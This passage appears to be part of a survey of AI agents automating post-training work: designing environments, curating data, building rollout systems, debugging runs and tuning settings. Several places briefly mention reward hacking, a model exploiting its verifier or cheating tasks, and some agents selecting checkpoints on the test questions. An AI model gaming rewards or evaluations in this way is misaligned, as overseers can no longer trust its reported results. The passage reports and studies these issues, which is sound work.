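Adjusting the settings therefore added 11.25, 6.47 and 3.56 points. The trained model was also a better designer than its untrained version, which at first put every puzzle on grids of 6×6 or smaller. The trained model used all eight sizes but put only 5% of the puzzles on the largest grid. It later cut that share to 3% and shifted puzzles towards 7×7, near the limit of what it could solve.

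The gains depend heavily on the prompt. When Chen and colleagues added full details of the algorithm and reward, the scores fell to 38.83, 24.76 and 14.22, all below those with fixed random settings. They also chose the best of six prompt designs by its results on the same test puzzles, which probably inflates the final scores. The baseline is also weak, because an engineer would choose better settings than one random draw. Chen and colleagues write in the introduction that the method beat larger commercial models at designing environments, but in the main tables they compare those models only as puzzle solvers.

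People did most of the environment engineering in this experiment. They wrote the generator, the reward, the validity checks and a set of guidelines, including advice to master simple puzzles before harder ones. The model chose the numerical settings, which is still useful because engineers often make the same adjustment by hand between training stages.

### Choosing and writing examples

Other tests fix the training code, so any improvement must come mainly from the data. The agent supplies a set of examples rather than an environment, which is simpler than preparing data for online reinforcement learning. But the agent still goes through much the same cycle of proposing data, training on it and revising it.

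In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, Kang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents a pool of 665,000 image-and-text examples. An agent had to choose 10,000 of them to fine-tune LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images. The agent could make ten selections per session and saw the results on eight benchmarks after each one. An automatic check rejected data that overlapped with the test questions.

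The model averaged 28.8 without fine-tuning and 37.1 after training on the whole pool. When it trained on examples selected by Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, it averaged 33.7 over three sessions. With the same number of examples, ICONS, a published selection method, scored 33.3. Random selections averaged 31.9, and the best of ten scored 32.5. The agent beat that best random selection by 1.2 points, which is the fairest comparison because the agent also kept the best of ten attempts.

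The agents ran the process reliably, causing fewer than ten crashes in more than 500 attempts. But Claude Code mostly adjusted the proportions of data from different sources, and only 27% of its attempts used a new kind of method. When Kang and colleagues required it to adapt a published method each time, that share rose to 67%, and its best session scored 34.9. ICONS needed 100,000 examples to score 34.5. The winning method chose examples that the model predicted poorly, then removed the most extreme ones because they were probably garbled.

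That session was exceptional, however. Sessions under this rule averaged 34.0, barely above the 33.7 without it. A different rule made the agent justify each change with evidence from earlier runs. This produced better-documented reasoning but reduced the average to 32.9.

*RSIBench-Data* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) gave agents more freedom. Four agents each had to improve Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base on six benchmarks, with 16 hours and $500 of training for each run. They could find or write examples, filter them and change a few training settings, but a fixed service ran the SFT. The table shows the final scores in percent.

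| Benchmark | Base model | Lowest agent | Highest agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 12.0 | 33.0 | 46.0 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 7.0 | 5.0 | 22.0 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.0 | 1.0 | 9.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 61.0 | 52.0 | 65.0 |
| AIME 2026 | 30.0 | 33.3 | 53.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 1.1 | 5.6 | 20.2 |

Agents improved the model in 20 of the 24 runs and made it worse in the other four. No agent was best throughout. Some of the gains are large, but Claude Opus 4.8 generated the reasoning and tool-use examples for every agent, so part of the improvement is distillation. The agents also chose their checkpoints using the same questions used for the final scores.

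Meng and colleagues emphasise that agents did not learn consistently from feedback. Of the 23 searches that continued after their best result, 18 ended with a worse result and five matched it. These counts are weaker evidence than they seem, because no search can end above its best result. Better evidence is that the first successful attempt remained the best in ten of the 24 runs. Runs typically had four or five successful attempts, so the first would be best about a quarter of the time if order made no difference. There is little sign that revised data was usually better than the first version.

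Revising the datasets was still worthwhile because it occasionally led to a breakthrough. On AIME, Claude Sonnet 5's first eight datasets all gave scores of 15% or less, at most half the untrained model's score, but the ninth gave 55%. On SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol taught the model to review its changes and submit them. Training on invented examples of the final submission lowered the score to 7%, while training on real submissions from successful attempts raised it to 9%.

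In a separate experiment, an agent running Kimi K2.6 tried to improve Kimi K2.6 on SWE-bench Pro. Its first scored attempt reached 8% because its code had deleted the tool results from the training examples. Repairs and new data raised the score to 21%, still below the original model's 33%. As a check, the agent trained the model on one tiny example, which barely changed the weights, and the resulting model scored 22%. It should have scored about the same as the original, so noise or a fault in the set-up may explain much of the apparent damage.

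Du, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *DataMaster*, built a scaffold specifically for this kind of search. Some steps look for new datasets and add them to a shared pool. Others clean and combine the datasets, train a model and record the result. The steps form a tree, so the agent can return to an earlier dataset and take it in a different direction. Software chooses which branch $v$ to extend by the highest value of

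$$\frac{R_v}{N_v}+c_t\sqrt{\frac{\log N_{\mathrm{Par}(v)}}{N_v}}$$

where $R_v$ is the branch's total reward so far, $N_v$ the number of visits to it, $N_{\mathrm{Par}(v)}$ the number of visits to its parent and $c_t$ a weight that shrinks over time. The first term favours branches that have done well, and the second favours those the search has rarely tried.

Du and colleagues tested the system on PostTrainBench's seven benchmarks, using one base model, Qwen3-1.7B, and allowing 12 hours per task. With GLM-5 as the agent's model, the average score rose from 8.5% to 31.2%. Claude Code with the same GLM-5 reached 11.5%, and the best competing system reached 19.1%. The official model scored 46.9%. These are simple averages, so they can't be compared with PostTrainBench's weighted scores.

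The scaffold evidently made a large difference, but it did not work well with every model. With GPT-5.4, the average was only 14.6%, apparently because that model made far fewer tool calls at each step. DataMaster did beat the official model on GPQA, by 31.02% to 30.35%, a difference of only three questions in 448. An audit of 7,479 training examples for GPQA found no copies of test questions.

### Environments at scale, and what people still check

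AI developers now use automated pipelines on a much larger scale. For *DeepSeek-V3.2*, one agent created 1,827 environments for general tasks, and another set up tens of thousands for fixing software bugs. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning for coding across about 120,000 environments. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes getting more from working environments by rewriting their tasks, inserting faults and increasing the difficulty. Gao and colleagues' RSI-Dojo has 281 tasks for teaching agents to train models.

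People mostly supply the starting material and the standards. In *GLM-5* (2026), agents drafted and built thousands of command-line environments, and another agent then revised them using rubrics that people wrote. The rubrics covered whether the software builds, whether the tests match the instructions and whether the model could cheat. More than 90% of the environments built successfully, but an environment that builds can still contain a faulty task. For *Micius-Flash* (2026), a model for engineering work, experts reviewed the semiconductor scenarios from which the pipeline generated its tasks.

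Outsiders can't easily tell how much human checking remains. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) notes that leading developers rely on synthetic data for agentic reinforcement learning but neither release it nor explain in detail how they make it. According to Luo and colleagues, teams that produce such data still pair people with a coding agent. The teams agree on acceptance criteria before writing any tasks, and a quality check sends back tasks that fall short.

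## Building and running the rollout system

Online reinforcement learning depends on a rollout system, the software that keeps the training cycle running. Agents can operate existing rollout systems. By November 2026, the best agents could also write one for a four-GPU machine and match a published human recipe. The published tests were run at a much smaller scale than the clusters that train large models.

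### One batch from prompt to weight update

The system runs the target model in two programs. An inference engine, such as vLLM or SGLang, generates text for many requests at once. A training engine, such as FSDP or Megatron-LM, calculates gradients and updates the weights. Engineers use two programs because each is much faster at its own job.

In *ThunderSync*, Kang, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model to fix software bugs, using four GPUs for generation and four for training. Each batch has 32 prompts with eight rollouts per prompt, so a queue in such a system would hand out 256 attempts per batch. In each attempt, the inference engine writes commands and a sandbox (an isolated copy of the code and tools) runs them, for up to 300 turns. *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the system must provision, prepare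 and reset a sandbox for each rollout, which is work that single-answer tasks don't require.

When an attempt ends, a verifier worker runs the tests and records a reward. The trainer needs that reward and the exact tokens the model generated. If the system saves only the text, converting it back into tokens may split the words differently, and the trainer would learn from a sequence the model never produced. rLLM, an open-source framework for training agents, avoids this with a gateway that records the tokens and their probabilities as they leave the inference engine.

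GRPO calculates advantages within each of the 32 groups. The training engine then updates the weights and sends them to every copy of the inference engine. Each copy loads the new weights, discards any stored calculations from the old ones and signals that it is ready for the next batch.

### Idle GPUs and outdated weights

In this synchronous schedule, the training GPUs wait for the slowest rollout. They were idle for 49.5% of each step in the *ThunderSync* measurements. Generation GPUs also go idle as rollouts finish, and stay idle while the training GPUs run.

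An asynchronous system starts generating the next batch of rollouts while the trainer is still working on the current one. This keeps more GPUs busy, but the new rollouts come from weights that are one update old. A fully asynchronous system removes the boundary between batches, so the weights may change several times during a long rollout. The trainer may then spend time correcting mistakes that the current model no longer makes.

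ThunderSync reduces the waiting without using outdated weights. GRPO can't calculate a rollout's advantage until the whole group has finished, but the trainer can already calculate $H_i$, the gradient of the rollout's log-probability. For a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_i$, mean reward $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the group's gradient is

$$g=\frac{1}{G\sigma}\left(\sum_i r_iH_i-\mu\sum_i H_i\right)$$

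apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero. The trainer adds each finished rollout to the two sums and combines them when the last reward arrives. This reached the same score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of bug fixing, up to 1.9 times faster than the synchronous schedule. After 128 GPU-hours with GRPO, it was also 2.47 percentage points ahead of the schedule with weights one update old. The next batch still has to wait for the slowest rollout.

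### When the two engines disagree

Even with identical weights, the inference and training engines give the same token slightly different probabilities. They use different low-level code and may add numbers in a different order, which changes how the results round. The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a tiny difference can change which sub-networks process a token.

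This disagreement enters the ratio in GRPO's objective, also called the importance ratio. For token $y_t$ after context $h_t$, the ratio has two factors:

$$\frac{\pi_\theta^{\mathrm{train}}(y_t\mid h_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}^{\mathrm{infer}}(y_t\mid h_t)}=
\frac{\pi_\theta^{\mathrm{train}}(y_t\mid h_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}^{\mathrm{train}}(y_t\mid h_t)}\times
\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}^{\mathrm{train}}(y_t\mid h_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}^{\mathrm{infer}}(y_t\mid h_t)}$$

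The first factor measures how far the weights have moved since generation, and GRPO's clipping limits its effect. The second measures the disagreement between the engines and would be 1 if they matched.

If the inference engine gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the training engine gives it 0.5005, the ratio is 1.001. If every token in a 10,000-token rollout had that ratio, the ratio for the whole rollout would be $1.001^{10{,}000}$, or about 22,000. In practice, many errors cancel. Independent errors of this size, equally likely to be positive or negative, would typically change the rollout's ratio by only about 10%. But *Singularity-Bench* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports gaps of 0.04 to 0.07 in log-probability per token, roughly 4% to 7%, in systems that agents built. Random errors of 5% would typically change the ratio by a factor of about 150 over 10,000 tokens.

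Many systems therefore correct each token separately and cap the correction, a method called truncated importance sampling. The cap keeps a few extreme ratios from dominating the update. But correcting each token separately is only approximate, because it doesn't account for how likely the model was to reach that token's context.

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) tested how much the disagreement matters by building an inference engine whose probabilities exactly match the trainer's. A 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model's training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 after step 280 with ordinary vLLM, but rose to 0.753 with the matching engine. In a separate GRPO run with a smaller model, a standard measure of drift stayed nearly flat for 700 steps while the reward was already falling, so an engineer watching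 only that measure would have missed the problem.

Researchers disagree about how best to fix the mismatch. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) recommends a more precise number format, because correcting the gradient still leaves a model tuned for one engine and deployed on another. *Beyond Precision* (2026) argues that the mismatch grows as training becomes unstable, and proposes lowering the learning rate when responses suddenly get longer. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates the lag caused by outdated weights, which grows with each update, from the numerical difference between engines, which stays roughly constant.

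### Using an existing framework

An engineer can use an existing framework, change its code, or write a new system. Using an existing framework may take little work. In rLLM, for example, the user writes one function that makes an attempt and another that scores it, and the framework handles the rest. A single command starts training on a built-in benchmark.

NVIDIA's *How to Run an Autoresearch Workflow with RL Agent Skills* (July 2026) describes an agent working with the company's NeMo RL framework. The agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5, had to get a short reinforcement-learning run working for a small vision-language model on one GPU. It downloaded the model, resolved software conflicts and fixed configuration problems until a training step finished, which took 40 to 60 minutes.

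This is a vendor's demonstration of its own product, and people did much of the preparation. They supplied a machine with the repository already downloaded and wrote three skills, which NVIDIA's *Agent Skills* describes as curated instruction files for coding assistants. One skill covered where to store large files and how to handle passwords, another covered keeping a diary of the session, and the third covered how to run experiments, log them and decide when to stop. People also chose the goals and time limits.

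The most striking result in the demonstration came from supervised fine-tuning (SFT), not reinforcement learning. Codex built a task in which the model counts coloured stars, then used SFT to raise the model's accuracy from 25.0% to 96.9%. In an earlier session, GRPO had failed to improve accuracy and Codex had proposed SFT instead. The test had only 64 images, so the scores correspond to 16 and 62 correct answers, but the gain is far too large to be luck. It shows that the agent could build a task and train a model on examples, but not that it could make online reinforcement learning work.

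### Changing a framework's code

The star-counting task also required a small extension to NVIDIA's software, and Codex had an existing environment to copy from. Codex then attempted a harder change, implementing a training algorithm called OAPL from a research paper. OAPL is designed for rollouts generated with outdated weights, so it affects both the loss and how generation and training are coordinated. Codex wrote the code and tests and began a ten-hour run on a 1.7-billion-parameter model. OAPL reached higher accuracy in fewer steps than DAPO, a variant of GRPO, but used far more tokens. NVIDIA recommends that a person review the plan before the agent writes code, and approve the code before a long run.

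*Φ-Bench* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is an independent test of this kind of work. Its 85 tasks come from research and from real training and inference software, including verl, a widely used reinforcement-learning framework. Claude Opus 5 had the best overall score, 36.5%. It scored 37.2% on tasks limited to one GPU kernel (a small program that runs on the GPU) but 21.6% on longer tasks that span several files.

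These scores reflect strict grading. On tasks that ask for faster code, an agent scores zero if it only matches the human solution's speed. If that solution makes the code 1.5 times as fast, the agent needs to make it 2.25 times as fast for full marks. Functional tasks are pass/fail, so an agent that misses one case scores zero. Agents with low scores may therefore have done a good deal of useful work, but the scores also suggest that agents can't yet be trusted to change a large training codebase without review.

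### Writing a new system

Zhou and colleagues gave agents the task closest to building a complete rollout system. Each agent had 12 hours, one machine with four GPUs and no internet access. It had to train GLM-4.7-Flash, a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, to work on code through a command line. The rules banned SFT and distillation, so the agent had to use reinforcement learning. People supplied 655 tasks with verifiers, a sandbox worker and a minimal starting framework. The agent had to write the multi-turn rollout and training code and decide how to divide the GPUs.

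| System | Average tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 38.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 51.7% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 53.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 53.3% |
| Human-built Miles recipe | 53.9% |

The score averages the success rates on 73 command-line tasks and 100 bug fixes from SWE-bench Verified. Opus 5.5 and the Miles-trained model each solved 18 tasks that the other missed, so the difference in score means little.

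Opus 5.5 put three GPUs on generation and one on training, and ran them asynchronously. It trained only about 1.5 billion of the model's parameters, so it could send the changed weights to the inference engine in about 0.8 seconds. Opus 5 trained all the parameters and needed about 21 seconds per transfer. Both used truncated importance weights to correct for the mismatch between engines, while GPT-6.1 Sol rejected any update where the mismatch was too large.

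The agents also had to deal with rounding. Many models store weights in BF16, a 16-bit format with only two or three significant digits. Near 0.01, neighbouring BF16 values are about 0.00006 apart, so an update of 0.000001 disappears when the system rounds the result. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol kept a more precise copy of the weights for training, and Opus 5 raised the learning rate.

The other eight agents did much worse. Seven made gains too small to distinguish from noise, mostly because few of their updates had any real effect, and one damaged the model. Zhou and colleagues report one score per agent, so it is unclear how reliably the top three would succeed again. The human baseline was a published recipe adapted from a larger machine. Matching it is impressive engineering, but a human team with 12 hours to tune the system for this machine might have done better.

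### Speeding up the inference engine

Generation takes up most of the time in agentic reinforcement learning, so a faster inference engine can shorten the whole run. *InferenceBench* (July 2026) gave agents two hours and one GPU to speed up a model. The best agent made it 8.08 times as fast as a simple baseline. vLLM's default settings made it 4.05 times as fast, and an ordinary automated search over those settings reached 11.53 times. Agents knew the relevant techniques but tried few of them, and 35% of their runs failed a check or left no working server.

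Newer agents with more time have beaten stronger reference systems. In a test by Zhou and colleagues, Opus 5.5 took 12 hours to write an engine for a 320-billion-parameter model. The engine earned a simulated $11.52 per GPU-hour, compared with $8.18 for SGLang. Six of the 11 agents' engines scored zero, and even the best agents were inconsistent. Over five runs at different reasoning settings, Opus 5.5 beat SGLang three times and GPT-6.1 Sol beat it once.

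In *ServerBench*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) found similar variation in 33 eight-hour projects on one or two GPUs. Agents delivered 22 systems that passed the checks, and 13 of those beat both vLLM and SGLang. Short tests missed serious faults. One system's cache worked when a passage first appeared but crashed when the passage was repeated. In GRPO, where every rollout in a group starts from the same prompt, that fault could stop training almost immediately.

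These serving tests also leave out part of a rollout engine's job. The model's weights never change during the tests, but in reinforcement learning the engine has to load new weights repeatedly and return accurate probabilities along with the text it generates.

### From one machine to a cluster

On one GPU, the training and inference engines share the same memory, so new weights don't have to cross a network. Opus 5.5's 0.8-second transfer involved only about 3 gigabytes, but a model with a trillion parameters takes about 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. That is more than 14 H200 GPUs can hold, before counting the memory needed for training. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* used 64 of these GPUs and combined four ways of dividing the model and its work among them. The inference engine may divide the model differently, so the system has to rearrange the weights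 after each update.

Hardware failures also become routine. If a GPU failed once every five years on average, an agent with one GPU would almost never see a failure in a 12-hour run, but a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would have a failure about every four and a half hours. The system must then replace the machine and recover unfinished rollouts without losing data or counting a crash as a wrong answer. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a system with capacity for 1,920 training GPUs and 8,576 inference GPUs, which processed more than 80 million rollouts. Its developers name recovery from failures as one of the main challenges, along with outdated weights and changing workloads.

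Evidence on work across several machines is limited and mixed. In *HPCAgent-Bench* (2026), agents wrote distributed machine-learning code for 16 GPUs on four machines. With hints about the communication library, eight of Qwen3.8-27B's 11 programs ran faster than PyTorch's distributed version. Programs by two other models ran at only 0.2 to 0.5 times PyTorch's speed. Zhou and colleagues also had agents share 16 GPUs among 28 models, and two of the 11 agents beat NVIDIA's software. Neither test required a training loop that recovers from failed machines while passing new weights between engines. Inside OpenAI, where the code has to work in large existing systems, agents' unassisted success rate on inference and serving code was only 25% in October 2026.

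## Monitoring and debugging training runs

Agents can often recover when a training program crashes, because the error message usually identifies the problem. They have more trouble with silent faults, where training continues normally but produces a poor model. They are improving at diagnosis. On OpenAI's test of real bugs from its own research, the top score rose from 50.5% in April 2026 to 78% in September.

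### What the signals mean

The average reward is the most obvious number to watch, but it covers only the training tasks and includes any verifier errors. Engineers therefore also test checkpoints on questions the model never trains on. If the reward rises but the score on these held-out questions doesn't, the model may be exploiting the verifier or memorising the training tasks.

The average reward can also look good after learning has stopped. Suppose each batch has 32 prompts with eight rollouts each, and the model starts out solving every prompt half the time. The average reward is 0.5, and nearly every group of eight rollouts contains both successes and failures. Later, the model always solves 24 of the prompts and never solves the other eight. The average reward is now 0.75, but the rewards within each group are identical, so GRPO gets no learning signal. Microsoft (2026) reports a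 less extreme case from its own agent training. Average reward rose while a shrinking share of rollouts supplied the learning signal, and some abilities got worse even though the dashboards looked healthy.

Engineers can catch this by tracking the share of groups that have no learning signal, or the standard deviation of the advantages across the batch, which gives the same information. GRPO scales the advantages in each mixed group to a standard deviation of 1, and in a uniform group they are all 0. If a share $f$ of the groups is mixed, the standard deviation across the batch is $\sqrt{f}$, so a value of 0.5 means that only a quarter of the groups provide a learning signal. A textbook chapter published by Manning uses this standard deviation to check the learning signal, and uses the average advantage as a sanity check because it should always be close to zero.

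If the KL divergence from the reference copy stays near zero for hundreds of steps, the weights may hardly be changing, for example because the updates are lost to rounding. A sudden jump suggests the updates are too large.

Entropy measures how undecided the model is about its next token:

$$H=-\sum_v \pi_\theta(v\mid h)\log\pi_\theta(v\mid h)$$

where $h$ is the text so far and the sum runs over every possible next token $v$. If four tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 1.39. If one has a probability of 97% and the other three have 1% each, it is 0.17. Very low entropy can mean that the model has stopped trying alternatives, and a sudden change can be a warning of instability.

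Response length is the easiest signal to interpret, especially when it reaches the limit. The table lists common patterns and the causes an engineer might suspect.

| Pattern | Likely causes | First check |
|---|---|---|
| Reward rises, held-out score doesn't | Reward hacking or memorised tasks | Read the highest-scoring rollouts |
| Reward flat from the start | Faulty verifier, tasks too hard or updates too small | Run the verifier on a known correct answer |
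| Most groups have uniform rewards | Tasks too easy or too hard | Measure the pass rate for each task |
| KL near zero for hundreds of steps | Weights hardly changing | Compare the weights before and after an update |
| KL jumps | Learning rate too high or an unstable run | Look at the batch just before the jump |
| Entropy falls close to zero | Model repeating one kind of answer | Compare answers to different prompts |
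| Length climbs to the limit | Model not stopping, or a reward that favours long answers | Read the ends of the longest rollouts |

The training loss, which engineers rely on in supervised fine-tuning, is of little use in GRPO. With one GRPO update per batch, every ratio $\rho_i$ is 1 and the reward part of the objective is the average advantage, which is zero whether or not the model is improving. The model can still learn, because the gradient depends on which rollouts have positive advantages. *The post-training instrument cluster* (von Csefalvay) warns that habits from supervised fine-tuning can lead even experienced engineers to confidently misread a GRPO run.

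*Teaching a 0.5B Model to Be an Executive Assistant*, a developer's account of a small GRPO project, shows several of these patterns occurring together. The model had to handle a simulated executive's emails and calendar. Training finished, but the model's score on hard tasks had fallen from 0.331 to 0.186. It had learned to give the same response to every input, which always earned a reward of 0.2. Identical rollouts earn identical rewards, so further training could not correct this. A chart of entropy or of uniform groups would probably have exposed the problem during training, but the developer discovered it only by comparing the scores afterwards.

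*RAGEN*, a project on training models for multi-turn tasks, found that early gains often gave way to a collapse in which models that had reasoned in varied ways began to repeat fixed phrases. The warning signs were shrinking variation in the rewards, falling entropy and spikes in the gradient. But entropy can stay high during some collapses, because a model may vary its wording while ignoring the question.

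### Why silent faults are harder for agents

After a crash, an agent has an error message, often with a file name and line number. It can change the code, run it again, and usually learn within minutes whether the program gets past that point. Language models have a lot of practice at this, since ordinary programming involves the same loop.

A silent fault gives the agent no reason to look for a problem. The log shows a finished job and a score, and the agent has to judge whether the score is lower than it should be, which requires some idea of what a healthy run would have achieved. A rising score can also hide a fault. In Dan Austin's project, rewards went up even though one term of the reward function never worked.

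Diagnosis is also difficult because many faults produce the same symptoms. A flat reward may come from a broken verifier, tasks that are too hard, a low learning rate or a mismatch between the inference and training engines. Testing each explanation can take hours of GPU time, and the result may be indistinguishable from noise. An agent can also make a change that raises the score for an unrelated reason and conclude that it has found the fault.

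A good control experiment helps. In one, Kimi K2.6 trained a copy of itself on a single tiny example to see whether the score would fall anyway. Few accounts of agents' work include such a careful check.

Some researchers are building separate tools for this kind of diagnosis. *Ekka* (2026), for example, deals with silent errors in inference software.

### A run with two visible failures

When Claude Opus 4.5 trained Gemma-3-4B for HumanEval in PostTrainBench, the score rose from 0% to 37.3%. The run shows how an agent deals with failures it can see. Rank and colleagues published a condensed record of the run's 104 turns.

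The first training job was meant to go through its examples twice, in 25,398 steps. It stopped after 9,646 steps, nearly six hours in. It ended with exit code 143, which means another program had sent it a signal to stop, and with a message that the command had timed out.

The agent identified the cause correctly, but it could have avoided the failure. At about 2.1 seconds per step, the full job needed around 15 hours. Timing the first 100 steps would have taken less than four minutes and shown that the plan couldn't work. When the job stopped, its progress bar still showed nine hours remaining. An engineer who checked the progress bar early on would probably have cancelled the job.

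For the second job, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and trained on each only once, which reduced the planned work about twentyfold. At the first job's speed, the second would have taken about 45 minutes, so the agent could have used more data. But the cautious plan left time to test the model and train again.

The error message for the second failure named the missing configuration file. The agent worked out that Gemma 3 needs this file to handle images as well as text, and downloaded a copy from the original model's page. The trained model then loaded and could be tested, so no one had to check the agent's reasoning to confirm the repair.

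The final round of training used 30,000 examples and went through them twice. The agent changed both settings together, so it is unclear which change helped. The score rose from 43 to 56 correct answers out of 150 in this round, and part of that gain could be luck. In this run, the agent kept the project going after two setbacks, but both came with an explicit error message.

### A model that never stops

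A language model generates one token after another until it produces a special end-of-sequence token or reaches a length limit. A setting saved with the model specifies which end-of-sequence token the inference engine looks for.

A base model often uses one token to mark the end of a document, while chat data uses another to mark the end of a turn. Suppose an agent fine-tunes the base model on chat data but leaves the inference engine set to stop only at the end-of-document token. When asked for 12 × 4, the trained model writes "48" and then the end-of-turn token, but the engine keeps generating. The model may write another question, answer that one too and continue until it reaches the length limit. A checker that reads the last number in the response will then mark the correct answer wrong.

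The training loss can look perfect in this case, because the model has learned its examples and only the setting is wrong. The loss is also little help if the model has failed to learn the final token, which can happen if the training code leaves that token out of the loss. Even when the loss includes that token, giving it a probability of 0.1% instead of 99% in a 300-token answer adds only about 0.02 to the average loss per token.

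The effects are easy to mistake for a lack of ability. A function-calling test may reject a correct call because of the text after it, and extra text can stop a correct program from running. If an answer that needs 200 tokens runs on to a limit of 16,000, the model also generates 80 times as many tokens as it needs to during testing. In online reinforcement learning, every rollout might hit the limit and score zero. An agent that sees only the rewards could conclude that the tasks are too hard and spend hours making easier ones.

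Gao and colleagues found this fault in 23 of 100 sampled runs in which agents trained models. GPT-5.4 often left the setting unchanged, and the models it trained gave overly long responses. Agents also spent many rounds trying new training recipes without examining the answers their models got wrong. They therefore wasted rounds on a simple fault that reading one response in full would often reveal.

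The fix is to make the saved setting match the token that ends the training examples, and to include that token in the loss. The agent can then generate a few dozen answers and check that nearly all end before the limit. Gao and colleagues also often saw termination failures with LoRA, and found that training all the weights with the correct setting prevented them. In the successful runs of an agent they had trained for this work, the early gains typically came from correcting the training and output format. In this case, the researchers made the diagnosis by reading the records after the runs had ended.

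### Tests of diagnosis

OpenAI-Proof Q&A, one of the hardest tests of diagnosis, used 20 research and engineering bottlenecks that OpenAI had encountered itself. Each had delayed a major project by at least a day, and some had affected large training runs or product launches. The model received the code and records of the original run and had to explain the cause of a problem, such as an unexpected drop in performance or a strange training metric. In April 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 5.8%, the highest of the three models it compared.

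That is only about one problem in 20, but it probably understates what the models could do. In July, OpenAI dropped the test from its standard set because some problems were unsolvable under the test conditions. OpenAI did not say how many, so the score can't be corrected for them.

The Internal Research Debugging Evaluation uses 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments, which took experienced researchers hours or days to solve. GPT-5.5 had a median score of 50.5%, not significantly better than GPT-5.4. GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra did meaningfully better, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a score of 78.05% for Astra, equivalent to 32 of the 41 bugs. This is still below the level OpenAI associates with "High" capability in self-improvement, which it defines as matching a strong mid-career research engineer. The smaller GPT-6 Sol and Luna scored slightly lower than their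 predecessors.

Real bugs are a better sample of what goes wrong in research than bugs planted in working code. But 41 is a small number, and outsiders can't inspect OpenAI's code or grading. The bugs also come from research experiments in general, so the score doesn't measure reinforcement-learning work alone.

In an additional analysis of GPT-5.5, OpenAI grouped the bugs by roughly how long a researcher would have needed to resolve them. The model was less reliable on bugs that would have taken longer, even though OpenAI counted any help that would have unblocked the researcher as a success, including a partial explanation. An agent working alone would have to finish the diagnosis itself, so a partial explanation would not be enough.

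The biggest limitation is that most of these tasks begin after a person has noticed that something is wrong. Six tasks in the evaluation come closer to testing whether a model can find silent faults, because it has to rediscover bad environments or misaligned behaviour that OpenAI found in real experiments, without being told what to look for.

### Agents that watch their own runs

Hugging Face's ml-intern is an open-source agent meant to handle the whole post-training cycle. Roucher's Product Hunt launch post, *ml-intern*, describes an agent that reads papers, prepares datasets, runs training jobs, debugs failures and tries again by itself. The post reports a gain of 22 points on GPQA in ten hours and a 60% improvement on HealthBench.

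These figures come from the agent's makers and measure the trained models rather than the agent's diagnoses. A large part of the 22-point GPQA gain could come from better formatting, because in PostTrainBench, adding a few examples to the prompt raised the base models' average on GPQA by 14 points without any training.

According to Claw Times, ml-intern diagnoses failures and repeats the process until its benchmark scores improve. This is a sensible way to get a better model, but the agent can stop without finding the cause of the failure. To confirm a diagnosis, it would have to undo the fix and check that the fault returns, ideally in a short run with nothing else changed. An outside engineer could then repeat the comparison.

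Better diagnostic tools may make this easier. Microsoft's *Diagnosing instability in production-scale agent reinforcement learning* (2026) notes that Hugging Face has added a set of diagnostics called the Post-Training Toolkit to its training library, TRL. The toolkit allows closed-loop monitoring, in which software uses measurements from a run to control it as it goes. A fixed rule can stop a job when KL divergence passes a limit, but an agent still has to find out why the divergence rose. Inside OpenAI, agents monitored training runs successfully without help 79% of the time in October 2026, though many of those runs may have had no difficult problems.

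## Choosing hyperparameters and spending the experiment budget

A training run without bugs can still waste GPU time if its settings don't suit the task. Agents are most useful for choosing settings when each run takes a lot of GPU time, since they can read the logs and change several settings at once. When runs take only minutes, ordinary search software does about as well. Agents are worse at managing the whole experiment budget. Many stop early, and they can mistake a lucky score for progress.

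### The settings that matter most

The table gives typical values for GRPO and the usual problems at each extreme. Most of the values come from *Cooperative Coevolution for Resource-Constrained Agentic LLM Post-Training* (2026). The rollout length is the default that *LLMZero* (Fang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used for a 4-billion-parameter model.

| Setting | Typical value | Too low | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|
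| Learning rate | 0.000001 | Weights barely change | KL divergence jumps and the score may collapse |
| Group size | 8 rollouts | Many groups have identical rewards | Generation costs more for little extra learning |
| Clipping range | 0.8 to 1.2 | Useful updates get cut off | Large updates make training unstable |
| KL weight ($\beta$) | 0.001 | Model can drift far from its starting point | Model stays too close to its starting point |
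| Rollout length | 6,144 tokens | Model runs out of room before it answers | Slow rollouts that use more memory |
| Sampling temperature | 1.0 | Rollouts are nearly identical | Rollouts become incoherent |

The sampling temperature $T$ controls how random the model's choice of next token is. If the model gives token $v$ a raw score $z_v$, it picks that token with probability proportional to $e^{z_v/T}$. Suppose there are only two tokens and their raw scores differ by 2. The model picks the higher-scoring one 88% of the time at a temperature of 1, 98% at 0.5 and 73% at 2.

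Published hyperparameter values vary widely. For LoRA, *Cooperative Coevolution* uses a learning rate of 0.000005, but Fang and colleagues' default is ten times higher. Setting the KL weight to zero is now common, according to *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026).

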